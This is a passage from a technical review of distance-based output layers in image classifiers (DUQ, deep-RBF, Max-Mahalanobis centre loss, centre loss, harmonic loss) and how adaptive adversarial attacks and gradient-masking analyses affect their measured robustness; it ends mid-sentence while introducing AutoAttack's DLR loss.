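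The penalty mattered on colour photographs. After training on CIFAR-10, DUQ gave a CIFAR-10 image lower uncertainty than a photograph of a house number 92.7% of the time with the penalty and 86.1% without it. An ordinary softmax network did so 90.6% of the time, so a distance threshold without the penalty was worse than a threshold on softmax uncertainty. The penalty lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and made each training pass almost four times as long. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites a warning that the reliability of such single-network methods depends on architecture and training choices.

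In *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey (2021) used the output layer of Habib Zadeh and colleagues in the steering network of a small self-driving car. A distance-based output layer needs classes, so they divided the steering range into ten steps of 6 degrees. The car stopped whenever the rejection score reached 0.6. They then laid black lines across the track to confuse the steering network and drove each version towards them 12 times.

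| Outcome | Ordinary network | Deep-RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Left the lane | 8 | 2 |
| Completed the track | 4 | 3 |
| Stopped after rejecting the image | not possible | 7 |

On 1,028 images with lines, the network detected 90.8%, compared with 90% for a separate monitoring network trained to reconstruct familiar images. It also raised fewer false alarms than the monitor. Steering and detection took 44 milliseconds per image in the single network, compared with 118 for the steering network and the monitor together. But the lines were conspicuous, and Burruss and colleagues did not adapt them to evade the rejection rule. The result shows that the layer can detect an unfamiliar track, which is easier than detecting an image designed to be accepted as familiar.

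Burruss and colleagues also tested data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training set. They added an image of a sticky note to some traffic signs and relabelled those signs as 80 km/h limits. With 35% of the training data poisoned, the attack worked on an ordinary network about 90% of the time and hardly ever on the deep-RBF version. Both networks failed once more than 70% of the data was poisoned.

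### Deep neural rejection

Another design leaves a trained network unchanged and adds SVMs with Gaussian kernels. *FADER* (2020) describes the earliest version, in which a single SVM takes the last hidden layer's output as input and the system rejects inputs far from all the SVM's stored training examples. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues argue in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) that one layer is not enough, because even a small perturbation can make an image's last-layer features indistinguishable from those of the target class. They attached SVMs to several layers and combined their scores with another Gaussian SVM.

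Unlike the earlier tests, theirs used an attack designed around the rejection rule. If s_y is the score of the correct class, the attack minimises

s_y − max_{j≠y} s_j,

where j ranges over the real classes and leaves out rejection. An attacker who only lowers s_y may end up in the rejected region. Raising the best wrong score at the same time leads the search towards an image that the system will accept.

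Sotgiu and colleagues set the threshold to reject 10% of clean images and ran the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As the L2 budget grew, the rejection rate first rose, because slightly altered images lay outside all the training clusters. At larger budgets it fell, because the altered images had reached the cluster of another class. Under attack, both rejecting systems did better than the undefended network, and the multi-layer version did slightly better than the single-layer one.

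Their scoring counts a rejected image as an error when there is no perturbation but as correct at any perturbation budget above zero. A system that refused every input would therefore score 0% without an attack and 100% under one, so the accuracy curves are hard to interpret without the 10% rejection rate on clean images. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) applies the single-layer idea to radio signals and formulates an attack with full knowledge of the defence.

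### Why unfamiliar inputs are easier to reject than attacks

In a large feature space, f often maps unfamiliar images far from every centre, but an attacker chooses where an image's features land. Suppose two centres are 10 apart and an image's features start at the first. Without rejection, the attacker has to move the features just over 5, past the midpoint. If the network rejects anything more than 3 from its nearest centre, the attacker has to move them 7. Reducing the threshold to 1 raises the required movement to 9, but the network then also rejects every clean image whose features are more than 1 from the nearest centre. Even the strictest threshold can at most double the required movement in this case.

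The size of the pixel change needed to produce that movement depends on f. The two aims conflict because detecting unfamiliar inputs requires an f that responds to differences between images, while resisting attacks requires features that move little when the pixels change slightly. Van Amersfoort and colleagues mention earlier work that tried to shrink gradients towards zero for robustness, but their own penalty also stops gradients from becoming too small. They did not test adversarial examples.

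Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, consider distance-based uncertainty especially easy to attack. In DUQ, moving the features towards a wrong centre first changes the predicted class and then lowers the reported uncertainty, so an attacker can do both with one objective. They say that this requires no additional perturbation, which is too strong if the network enforces a threshold. The attacker in the example then has to continue from 5 to 7, though in the same direction.

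Even inputs far from the data may need only a small change to be accepted. Habib Zadeh and colleagues also ran L-BFGS from 200 images of grey noise whose pixels had a standard deviation of 0.1. The deep-RBF network trained without noise accepted these images as chosen digits after an average change of 0.040 per pixel, less than half the noise's standard deviation. The stricter threshold did not increase this figure, but training with noise raised it to between 0.089 and 0.094. A change of only 0.019 was enough for the softmax network trained without noise. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, turned the same idea into a general attack on unfamiliar images, whose targets included DUQ.

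Limiting pixel values can help an attacker avoid rejection. In *Metric as Transform* (2024), networks of distance-based units rejected fewer adversarial examples when the attack was limited to pixel values between −1 and 1, the range of real inputs, than when it could use values from −10 to 10. The wider range allows images unlike any real input, which a distance threshold is good at catching. Units whose centres resembled training images rejected the most adversarial examples.

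An attacker may also want the system to reject inputs. Ledda and colleagues describe attacks that raise uncertainty on ordinary inputs until the people or software relying on the system disregard its answers. For example, if a car stops whenever its network rejects an image, an attacker could stop it by making the road look unfamiliar to the network.

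## Do fixed or learned class centres make a network robust?

With two centres 10 apart, a rejection threshold can at most double the distance an attacker has to move the features. Other researchers instead trained networks to gather each class tightly around a centre and to keep the centres far apart. If an image's features lie on the centre of its class and the nearest wrong centre is 15 away, an attacker has to move them at least 7.5 to change the prediction.

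Placing class centres far apart does not guarantee robustness, because it does not limit how far a small change in the input can move the features. Suppose two centres are 2 apart and an attacker can move the features by 1.5, which is enough to cross the midpoint. Multiplying all the features by 10 puts the centres 20 apart, but the same change in the pixels now moves the features by 15, so the attack still works. Robustness depends on the ratio between the distance separating the centres and the distance an attacker can move the features, and a loss computed only from the features of unaltered training images controls only the first.

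Placing class centres far apart can even make the features move further for a given change in the image. If two images of different classes are 10 apart in pixel space and their features must be 15 apart, the features must move 1.5 on average for each unit along the line between the images. If both classes also form tight clusters, most of that movement must happen over a short part of the line. The attack is hard only if that part is far from both images, and only experiments can show whether training puts it there.

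### Placing the centres as far apart as possible

Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, worked out the best positions for K centres at a fixed distance C from the origin. The best arrangement is a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. Every pair of centres then has the inner product −C²/(K − 1), so the squared distance between any two is

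‖μ_i − μ_j‖² = C² + C² − 2μ_i·μ_j = 2C² + 2C²/(K − 1) = 2C²K/(K − 1).

With C = 10 and K = 10, this is 222, so the centres are 14.9 apart.

Placing K class centres at the vertices of a regular simplex keeps the closest pair as far apart as possible on a sphere of radius C. For any K centres on this sphere, the squared length of their sum equals KC² plus the inner products of all ordered pairs of distinct centres. This can't be negative, so the average inner product is at least −C²/(K − 1), which is the inner product of every pair in the simplex. In any arrangement, some pair has an inner product at or above this average, so that pair is no farther apart than the centres of the simplex.

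Pang and colleagues construct the simplex by putting the first centre on the first axis at length 1. For each later centre, they choose the coordinates one at a time so that its inner product with every earlier centre is −1/(K − 1), and use one more coordinate to bring its length to 1. For three classes this gives (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87). They then multiply every centre by C to set the scale. The method needs at least K − 1 features.

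Their case for robustness assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in all directions. When the clouds are well separated, the average distance from a random member of one class to the boundary with another is about half the distance between the two centres. They define robustness as the smallest such average over all pairs of classes, and the simplex maximises it, at about 7.5 in the example. But the theorem measures distance in the space where the data are Gaussian, which for images is the feature space. They only expect robustness there to carry over to the pixels.

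Arranging the centres as a simplex adds little distance between them when there are many classes. Perpendicular centres of length 10 are 14.1 apart, and the simplex increases that distance by 5% with ten classes and 0.5% with a hundred. The distance depends mostly on C, which Pang and colleagues chose for its low validation error on clean images. They report that the clusters overlapped when C was small, and they warn that a large C encourages overfitting.

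### Fixed centres with a softmax loss

The 2018 network keeps these centres fixed and trains only the feature extractor. It computes class probabilities with a softmax over −½‖f(x) − μ_k‖² and minimises cross-entropy, so its output layer is equivalent to a linear one. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a 32-layer version had an error rate of 8.04%, compared with 7.13% for ordinary softmax.

Pang and colleagues attacked it with iterated FGSM, both untargeted and targeted at the class with the lowest predicted probability. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent and the perturbation budget as a fraction of the brightness range.

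| L∞ budget | Softmax, untargeted | Softmax, targeted | Fixed centres, untargeted | Fixed centres, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 91.2 | 70.0 |
| 0.12 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 90.1 | 42.5 |
| 0.20 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 89.7 | 31.2 |

The untargeted results look suspiciously good. A budget of 0.20 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 51 of the 255 brightness steps, yet accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. The targeted attack was far more effective, even though it is harder to make the network predict one particular class.

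The probable cause is gradient masking. When the features lie on the correct centre, every other class scores 111 lower and so has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. This rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the untargeted attack gets no gradient. The targeted attack still gets a large gradient because it uses the logarithm of the wrong class's probability.

The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled both networks nearly every time. On CIFAR-10, it needed a root-mean-square change of 2.8 brightness steps per pixel against the fixed centres and 0.67 against softmax. The fixed centres therefore increased the necessary change about fourfold, but it was still tiny.

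A year later, the same group retested the 2018 layer with PGD. At a budget of 8/255, slightly smaller than any in the table, untargeted PGD with 50 steps reduced its accuracy to 9.7%, and targeted PGD reduced it to 1% or less.

### Dropping softmax from training

That second test appears in Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, where they blame softmax for the weakness of the earlier layer. They keep the simplex centres but replace cross-entropy with the Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss,

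½‖f(x) − μ_y‖²,

where y is the correct class. LeNet-5 could already train in this way, since its fixed bitmaps also ruled out a collapse to a single point. At test time the network chooses the nearest centre.

They object to softmax because cross-entropy keeps falling as features move outwards, as at the point (10, 0) in the earlier two-centre example, so training does not push the features of a class to gather in one place. The MMC loss is lowest at the class centre and grows in every direction away from it.

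Pang and colleagues link this to robustness through sample density, which is the number of training images whose features fall in a small region, divided by the region's volume. Earlier theoretical work found that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. Because collecting more images is expensive, Pang and colleagues propose packing the features of the existing images more densely, which should give the network enough examples in each neighbourhood.

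They compare the density under the two losses by counting the images that share a region. Under softmax, an image's position depends on both its correct class and its strongest competitor, so K classes give roughly K² groups. Under the MMC loss, it depends only on the correct class, which gives K groups. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, so each group has about 500 images under softmax and 5,000 under MMC.

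The MMC loss also confines low-loss images to a small region of feature space. Images with a loss near c lie in a thin spherical shell around their centre, and with d features the shell's volume shrinks in proportion to c^((d−2)/2) as c falls. The paper gives the exponent as (d − 1)/2 because its derivation leaves out how the shell's thickness depends on c, but this doesn't affect the argument.

The next step is weak because packing the features of clean images closely together adds no information about altered images, and the theorem does not establish where the features of an altered image go. The earlier result about data concerned examples in the input space, and packing the features does not change the number of images there.

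### Attacks on the MMC loss

A standard PGD attack follows the cross-entropy loss, so Pang and colleagues adapted it to use the distances instead. Their untargeted version maximises the distance from the correct centre, and the targeted version minimises the distance to a chosen wrong one. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD. The last four rows are for networks that also had adversarial training with 10-step PGD at 8/255, either targeted or untargeted.

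| Training | Clean | 8/255, targeted | 8/255, untargeted | 16/255, targeted | 16/255, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 92.9 | ≤ 1 | 3.6 | ≤ 1 | 2.6 |
| Simplex centres with softmax (2018) | 92.4 | ≤ 1 | 9.7 | ≤ 1 | 5.5 |
| MMC, random centres | 92.3 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 8.6 | 11.6 |
| MMC, simplex centres | 92.7 | 26.6 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 17.5 |
| Softmax, targeted adversarial training | 83.7 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 31.2 | 16.0 |
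| MMC, targeted adversarial training | 83.0 | 67.0 | 53.5 | 44.7 | 45.1 |
| Softmax, untargeted adversarial training | 80.9 | 69.4 | 53.9 | 38.5 | 21.5 |
| MMC, untargeted adversarial training | 81.8 | 70.1 | 55.0 | 39.9 | 27.7 |

Without adversarial training, the MMC network kept 24.8% accuracy under the untargeted attack at 8/255, about half of what adversarial training achieved with an ordinary softmax layer. But it lost almost no clean accuracy and took little extra time to train. The loss function mattered more than the arrangement of the centres. Replacing softmax with MMC raised accuracy from 9.7% to 18.4% with centres placed at random on the sphere, and arranging them as a simplex added another 6.4 points.

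Combining MMC with untargeted adversarial training gained only 1.1 points at 8/255. The gains at 16/255 were larger but very uneven. When the untargeted attack's budget doubled to 16/255, the MMC network with targeted adversarial training lost 8 points, while the one with untargeted adversarial training lost 27. The attack may simply have worked badly on the network that lost 8.

Measured accuracy depended heavily on the number of attack steps. With 10 steps instead of 50, the plain MMC network appeared to keep 36.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 48.7% under the targeted one. Pang and colleagues also ran the attacks for 100 and 200 steps and found no further decline in accuracy.

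More attack steps cannot make up for a poor objective. Maximising the distance from the correct centre may push the features away from every centre while the correct one remains the nearest. A better objective is to minimise the distance to the nearest wrong centre minus the distance to the correct one. In their appendix, Pang and colleagues call this difference the optimal choice for causing a wrong prediction, but they used it only in the Carlini-Wagner attack. In that test, the average L2 change needed for an untargeted attack was 0.07 for softmax, 0.17 for MMC, and 0.63 for softmax with targeted adversarial training.

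They also tried the black-box attack SPSA. At 8/255, accuracy under the untargeted version was 57% when each gradient estimate used 128 random points and 37% when it used 8,192. SPSA never did more damage than 50-step PGD, so uninformative gradients probably do not explain the result. However, SPSA maximised the same distance as PGD, so it shares that objective's weakness. Independent researchers later attacked MMC networks with other objectives.

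CIFAR-100 has the same number of images but ten times as many classes. Pang and colleagues tested MMC on it without adversarial training.

| Network on CIFAR-100 | Clean | 8/255, targeted | 8/255, untargeted | 16/255, targeted | 16/255, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 32 layers | 72.3 | ≤ 1 | 7.4 | ≤ 1 | 4.7 |
| MMC, 32 layers | 71.9 | 15.1 | 21.9 | 8.0 | 15.7 |
| Softmax, 110 layers | 74.8 | ≤ 1 | 7.3 | ≤ 1 | 4.5 |
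| MMC, 110 layers | 73.2 | 23.7 | 16.5 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

They conclude that MMC makes better use of deep networks. On CIFAR-10, the deeper network was more robust to both kinds of attack, but on CIFAR-100 it was more robust to targeted attacks and less robust to untargeted ones. If an attacker can choose either kind, the relevant figure is the lower of the two accuracies. At 8/255, that was 16.5% for the deeper network and 15.1% for the shallower one.

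### Centres that follow the data

Fixed centres treat all classes as equally different, although a cat looks more like a dog than like a lorry. Other methods let the centres adapt to the data, such as centre loss, which Wen and colleagues introduced for face recognition in 2016. It adds the term (λ/2)‖f(x) − c_y‖² to the usual cross-entropy, where c_y is a centre that training updates as the features of class y change. Training on this term alone would collapse the features of all classes to a single point, so cross-entropy is needed to keep the classes apart. At test time the network uses its ordinary softmax layer and does not use the centres.

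Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018), in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*, tested centre loss as a defence. They set λ = 1 and trained five copies of each network. The table gives mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Network | PGD, softmax | PGD, with centre loss | Carlini-Wagner, softmax | Carlini-Wagner, with centre loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
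| VGG-19 | 8.47 | 27.61 | 8.98 | 47.06 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 29.26 | 0.00 | 59.57 |
| DenseNet-40 | 0.29 | 23.91 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Of two networks trained with the same loss on the same images, one kept 60% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack and the other kept almost none. Where accuracy stayed high, the attack's search probably stalled, as it seems to have done on the radial blocks. Agarwal and colleagues state no budget for the CIFAR attacks, so the PGD figures are hard to compare with other work. On MNIST, centre loss raised accuracy under PGD only from 0.01% to 0.08%.

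Centre loss gave no consistent benefit in black-box tests. Against an attack that changes a single pixel, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.2% to 84.7% but lowered DenseNet-40's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 57.1% to 51.4%. Combined with adversarial training, centre loss raised DenseNet-40's accuracy under iterated FGSM from 66.3% to 72.6% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 44.5% to 35.9% on CIFAR-100.

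In 2019, Pang and colleagues also attacked a network trained with centre loss. Under untargeted 50-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 4.3%, compared with 3.6% for plain softmax. They attribute the poor result to the trade-off between the two loss terms, since cross-entropy spreads the features out while centre loss pulls them together.

Convolutional prototype learning removes the softmax layer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, train one or more centres per class along with the feature extractor and choose the class of the nearest centre. One of their losses is cross-entropy over a softmax of negative squared distances. Because this loss leaves the class boundaries linear, they added a penalty on the squared distance to the nearest centre of the correct class, which makes each cluster compact.

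Yang and colleagues open their paper with adversarial examples and attribute them to the softmax layer, but they ran no adversarial attack. By "robust" they mean that the network can reject unfamiliar images, add new classes and learn from few examples. Using distance to decide what to reject, a network trained on MNIST accepted 99.2% of test digits and rejected 99.99% of CIFAR-10 photographs, whereas a softmax network that accepted 99.1% of the digits rejected only 25% of the photographs. The distance-based networks matched softmax in accuracy on clean images, even on a set of Chinese characters with 3,755 classes, and using several centres per class did not help. Photographs are easy to tell from digits, so these results don't show how the network would handle a digit altered on purpose.

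### Separating the classes at several depths

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, did design their centres against attack. For an image of class y, their prototype conformity loss is

‖f(x) − μ_y‖ − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠y} (‖f(x) − μ_j‖ + ‖μ_y − μ_j‖).

The first term pulls the features towards the correct centre. The other two push the features away from the wrong centres and the centres away from each other. Training adds these terms to cross-entropy at several depths, where small side branches turn a hidden layer's output into features with their own centres. Separating the classes in earlier layers should stop a perturbation from growing on its way to the output.

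Scaling up the features and centres lowers this loss without making the network more robust. With two centres 10 apart and the features on the correct one, the loss is −20. Doubling all the features and centres lowers it to −40 but also doubles how far the attack moves the features. The loss has no lower bound, so only cross-entropy and the other limits on training keep the features from growing.

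Mustafa and colleagues offer a valid guarantee. If a perturbation within the budget can move the features by at most a distance r, no attack can succeed when the closest samples of different classes are more than 2r apart. However, their loss does not limit r, and they do not calculate r for any network.

They tested the method against 10-step PGD, with L∞ budgets of 0.3 for the two greyscale datasets and 0.03 (about 8/255) for the colour images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

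| Dataset | Softmax | Prototype conformity | Prototype conformity with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0 | 19.9 | 39.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.0 | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.17 | 25.9 | 36.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.6 | 33.7 | 47.7 |

Applying the loss at several depths seemed to improve robustness. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 13.6% with the loss on only the last feature layer, 20.7% with it on two layers and 27.2% with it on three. Applying it only to the first layer left accuracy under PGD at 0.01% and reduced clean accuracy from 90.8% to 74.3%.

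At a budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues' network kept 39.3% accuracy without adversarial training, below the 48.5% they list for standard PGD adversarial training. With adversarial training added, their network reached 58.5%. Its accuracy on clean images also rose, from 90.5% to 91.9%, whereas adversarial training lowered the softmax network's clean CIFAR-10 accuracy by 9 to 12 points in Pang and colleagues' experiments. The adversarial examples used to train Mustafa and colleagues' network may have been too weak to cause the usual drop in clean accuracy.

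Mustafa and colleagues tested an adaptive attack in which the attacker knew the centres and used PGD to maximise the combined loss. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 27.2% to 27.1% without adversarial training and from 46.7% to 44.8% with it. They also report that PGD beat FGSM, direct attacks beat transferred ones, and larger budgets did more damage. They conclude that their method does not mask gradients. However, a network can pass all these checks and still have many adversarial examples that 10 steps of PGD miss. In Pang and colleagues' tests, going from 10 to 50 steps removed almost a third of the MMC network's apparent accuracy. Later evaluators ran longer attacks on Mustafa and colleagues' defence.

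### Distance-based heads since 2025

Recent work on the last layer, or head, mostly has aims other than robustness. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (Baek, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces harmonic loss, which replaces the exponentials in softmax with powers of distance. The probability of class k is d_k^(−n) / Σ_j d_j^(−n), where d_k is the Euclidean distance from the features to the class's centre and n is a fixed exponent. Multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the network cannot lower the loss just by enlarging its features. The loss reaches its minimum at a finite point, the centre of the correct class.

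The point (10, 0) is at distances 9 and 11 from the two centres in the earlier example. Softmax over squared distances gives the first class a probability of almost 1, but the harmonic version with n = 2 gives it 121/(81 + 121), or 0.60. The harmonic version still predicts the class of the nearest centre, and the feature extractor can still be as steep as before. Baek and colleagues claim that the harmonic loss makes features more interpretable, reduces the need for data and shortens the delay before a network generalises, but they do not claim that it resists adversarial examples. A follow-up, *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026), tries other distances and examines accuracy, interpretability and energy use.

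Simplex centres have also found new uses. *Global Pre-fixing, Local Adjusting* (2025) applies the geometry to continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, which is a different problem from resisting attack. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) does address robustness, for datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others. During adversarial training, the common classes tend to crowd the weight vectors of the rare ones together. The method counters this with the penalty

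‖WᵀW − αI − β11ᵀ‖²,

where W holds the weight vectors, I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. WᵀW contains all the inner products, so the penalty is zero when every weight vector has the same length and every pair has the same angle. The simplex is the case α = C²K/(K − 1) and β = −C²/(K − 1). The paper argues that a larger smallest angle gives a larger certifiable margin, though turning an angle between weights into a number of pixels also requires a bound on the feature extractor.

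The most direct recent test is in Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Wang trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and it held up much better under small L∞ perturbations with a plain distance head than with an ordinary one. This is because a perturbation changes an ordinary score by a larger fraction of its value than it changes a distance. In a network trained on ImageNet, feature vectors were on average at 90° to the weight vectors of wrong classes, where the ordinary score is close to zero and almost any change is large by comparison.

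That explanation is weak, because the prediction depends on the difference between two scores, not on the percentage change in either one. If a wrong class's score rises from 0.1 to 1.1, it becomes eleven times larger but gains only 1 on the correct class's score, the same as if it had risen from −20 to −19. Any advantage must come from the trained features, since the nearest-centre rule itself is linear.

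Wang also found that a plain distance head has trouble when there are many classes. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, it lowered accuracy under attack from 58.3% to 55.1%. Wang's remedy mixes two sets of centres. The first set contains running averages of each class's features over the training data. The second contains averages over the current batch of images, grouped by the class that the original head predicts. Wang puts the mixed head on an adversarially trained network, keeps the feature extractor frozen, and then gives the head some adversarial training.

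This raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by 1.6 to 5.6 points for four published models. The strongest model went from 74.1% to 76.4%. The gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 to 2.7 points on ImageNet at 4/255. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

The batch averages make these gains hard to verify. A small change to an image can switch the original head's prediction, which moves the image from one average to another. The centres then jump, so gradients are a poor guide for attacks. In early experiments, Wang found that a head using only batch averages owed its apparent robustness entirely to this effect. In the final evaluation, Wang therefore attacks the original head and a smoothed copy of the new one, tests the resulting images on the real model, adds a black-box attack and reports the lowest accuracy. This test is more careful than those of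 most earlier defences, but its gradient attacks are still transfer attacks, and a stronger attack could erase a gain of one or two points.

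## What happens when the attack targets the distance rule?

Pang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with their Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss and no adversarial training. It classified about 25% of images correctly under their own PGD attacks at 8/255. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then aimed an attack directly at the class centres, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

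They re-evaluated thirteen recent defences, including the MMC network. They chose it to represent defences that replace the softmax cross-entropy loss, and expected it to be a strong candidate because it improved on the 2018 version with the same centres. Their attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, although most of the designers had already run adaptive attacks of their own. The new attacks needed only techniques already in the literature.

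### Why cross-entropy gives the attacker no signal

Standard attack software expects a score for each class, called a logit, which it passes through softmax. A distance-based network has no such scores, so the usual substitute is the negative distance to each centre. Tramèr and colleagues found that in the MMC network, the largest of these values was typically near 0 and the others near −200.

These numbers follow from the simplex geometry. When the features lie on the correct centre, their squared distance is 0 to that centre and 222 to each of the others. The re-evaluation gives the logits as plain distances, which would put the wrong classes near −15, so the code presumably used squared distances.

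Softmax gives a wrong class with a logit of −200 a probability of about e^(−200), or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so this probability becomes exactly zero and that of the correct class becomes exactly 1. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

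(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{j≠y} p_j ∇z_j,

where z_j is the logit of class j, p_j is its probability and y is the correct class. With p_y = 1 and every other p_j = 0, all the terms vanish.

The rounding matters more than the small size of the gradient. Under an L∞ budget, PGD normally uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a component of 10⁻³⁰ changes a pixel as much as a component of 1. But a component rounded to exactly zero has no sign, so PGD leaves that pixel unchanged.

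The gap between logits depends on the scale the designer chooses. If the simplex centres had length 1 instead of 10, the squared distance between them would be 2.2, and softmax would leave a usable gradient. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which class scores highest. Croce and Hein did this to a different kind of defence, where almost every component of the gradient was zero, and it made PGD much more effective. Large gaps between logits can therefore mislead an evaluator whether or not the network uses distances.

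### Aiming at the wrong centres

Tramèr and colleagues first divided the MMC network's logits by a large constant, a method that had already defeated an earlier defence with similarly extreme logits. This lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. They found even this small drop worrying, because rescaling leaves every prediction the same and so should not help an attack that already works well. But most of the apparent robustness remained, so they looked for a loss that matched the network's decision rule more closely.

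The theory behind the MMC loss is complicated, but the trained network just chooses the nearest centre. They therefore minimised

‖f(x) − μ_j‖²

for each wrong class j in turn, and counted the attack as successful if any of the nine attempts changed the prediction. This is the attack that reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, with a budget of ε = 0.031, or about 8/255.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the features is 2(f(x) − μ_j), so a step down the gradient moves the features straight towards the wrong centre, μ_j. Because the centres are 14.9 apart, the gradient has a length of about 30 when the features are at the correct centre, and it shrinks only as they approach μ_j.

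The untargeted attack that Pang and colleagues used maximises the distance from the correct centre. Its gradient is 2(f(x) − μ_y), which is zero at the correct centre, where training tries to put the features. If the features are slightly off the centre, the attack pushes them further in the same direction. With the correct centre at (1, 0) and the only wrong centre at (−1, 0), it would push features at (1.1, 0) away from the wrong centre.

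This doesn't explain why the targeted attack in the original paper also failed. That attack minimised the distance to one wrong centre, which is the same loss apart from a factor of ½, yet accuracy remained at 26.6%. Trying all nine wrong classes instead of one probably accounts for much of the difference. If each attempt independently failed on 26.6% of images, accuracy would fall to 0.5% after four attempts. However, attempts on the same image are not independent, and the two groups may also have used different numbers of steps and random starts.

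The two papers also disagree about which attacks the original evaluation used. Tramèr and colleagues say that it used standard cross-entropy attacks and did not analyse adaptive ones, but Pang and colleagues list four distance-based attack objectives in their appendix and report their main PGD results for two of them. The code page for the defence, *Max-Mahalanobis Training*, suggests a possible reason for the confusion. Its attack scripts use cross-entropy by default, and users have to edit a function by hand to run an adaptive attack.

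Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences and offered to share code or adversarial examples. One group did not respond, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. The code page contains no reply to the re-evaluation.

### Codewords instead of centres

Tramèr and colleagues noted that the MMC network resembles another of the thirteen defences, an ensemble that Verma and Swami proposed in 2019. The ensemble assigns each class a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and uses a separately trained classifier to predict each bit. It then chooses the class whose codeword is nearest to the predicted bits. Ten classes need at least four bits, but a longer code can still give the right answer when a few classifiers are wrong.

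Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure cannot reflect real robustness, because with pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten equally common classes. They had cited the fall in accuracy at large budgets as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have fallen much further.

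The problem was again in the computation between the features and the loss. Each classifier's output passed through a sigmoid, then a logarithm, then softmax, and the cross-entropy loss applied a second logarithm. This sequence is numerically very unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the difference between class scores, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each wrong class from five random starting points and counted a success at any step, which brought accuracy below 5%.

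An error-correcting code protects against a few independent errors. If two codewords differ in 16 bits, for example, the ensemble still decodes correctly with up to seven of those bits wrong. But an attacker can push all the classifiers towards the same wrong codeword, so their errors are not independent.

### Matching the features of a real image

An attacker doesn't have to use the stored centre as the target. In a feature-matching attack, which Sabour and co-authors introduced in 2016, the attacker picks an ordinary image x_t from another class and minimises

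‖f(x′) − f(x_t)‖²,

where x′ is the altered image. If the match is exact, every later part of the network gives the same output for x′ as for x_t. This includes any rejection rule that uses only those features, so a system that accepts x_t must also accept x′. An approximate match is enough if the features land within the rejection threshold.

Tramèr and colleagues used this attack on a defence that combined a generative classifier with a detector. The CIFAR-10 version worked on the features of VGG, a standard convolutional network. An ordinary attack on the classifier alone cut its accuracy below 5%, and the detector caught only about 10% of those adversarial examples. Matching the VGG features to those of an image from another class fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. The detector depended on the extracted features just as a distance threshold does, although the defence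 did not use class centres.

### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators could apply it without tuning it for each defence. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if none of them causes a misclassification. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients.

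The DLR loss is

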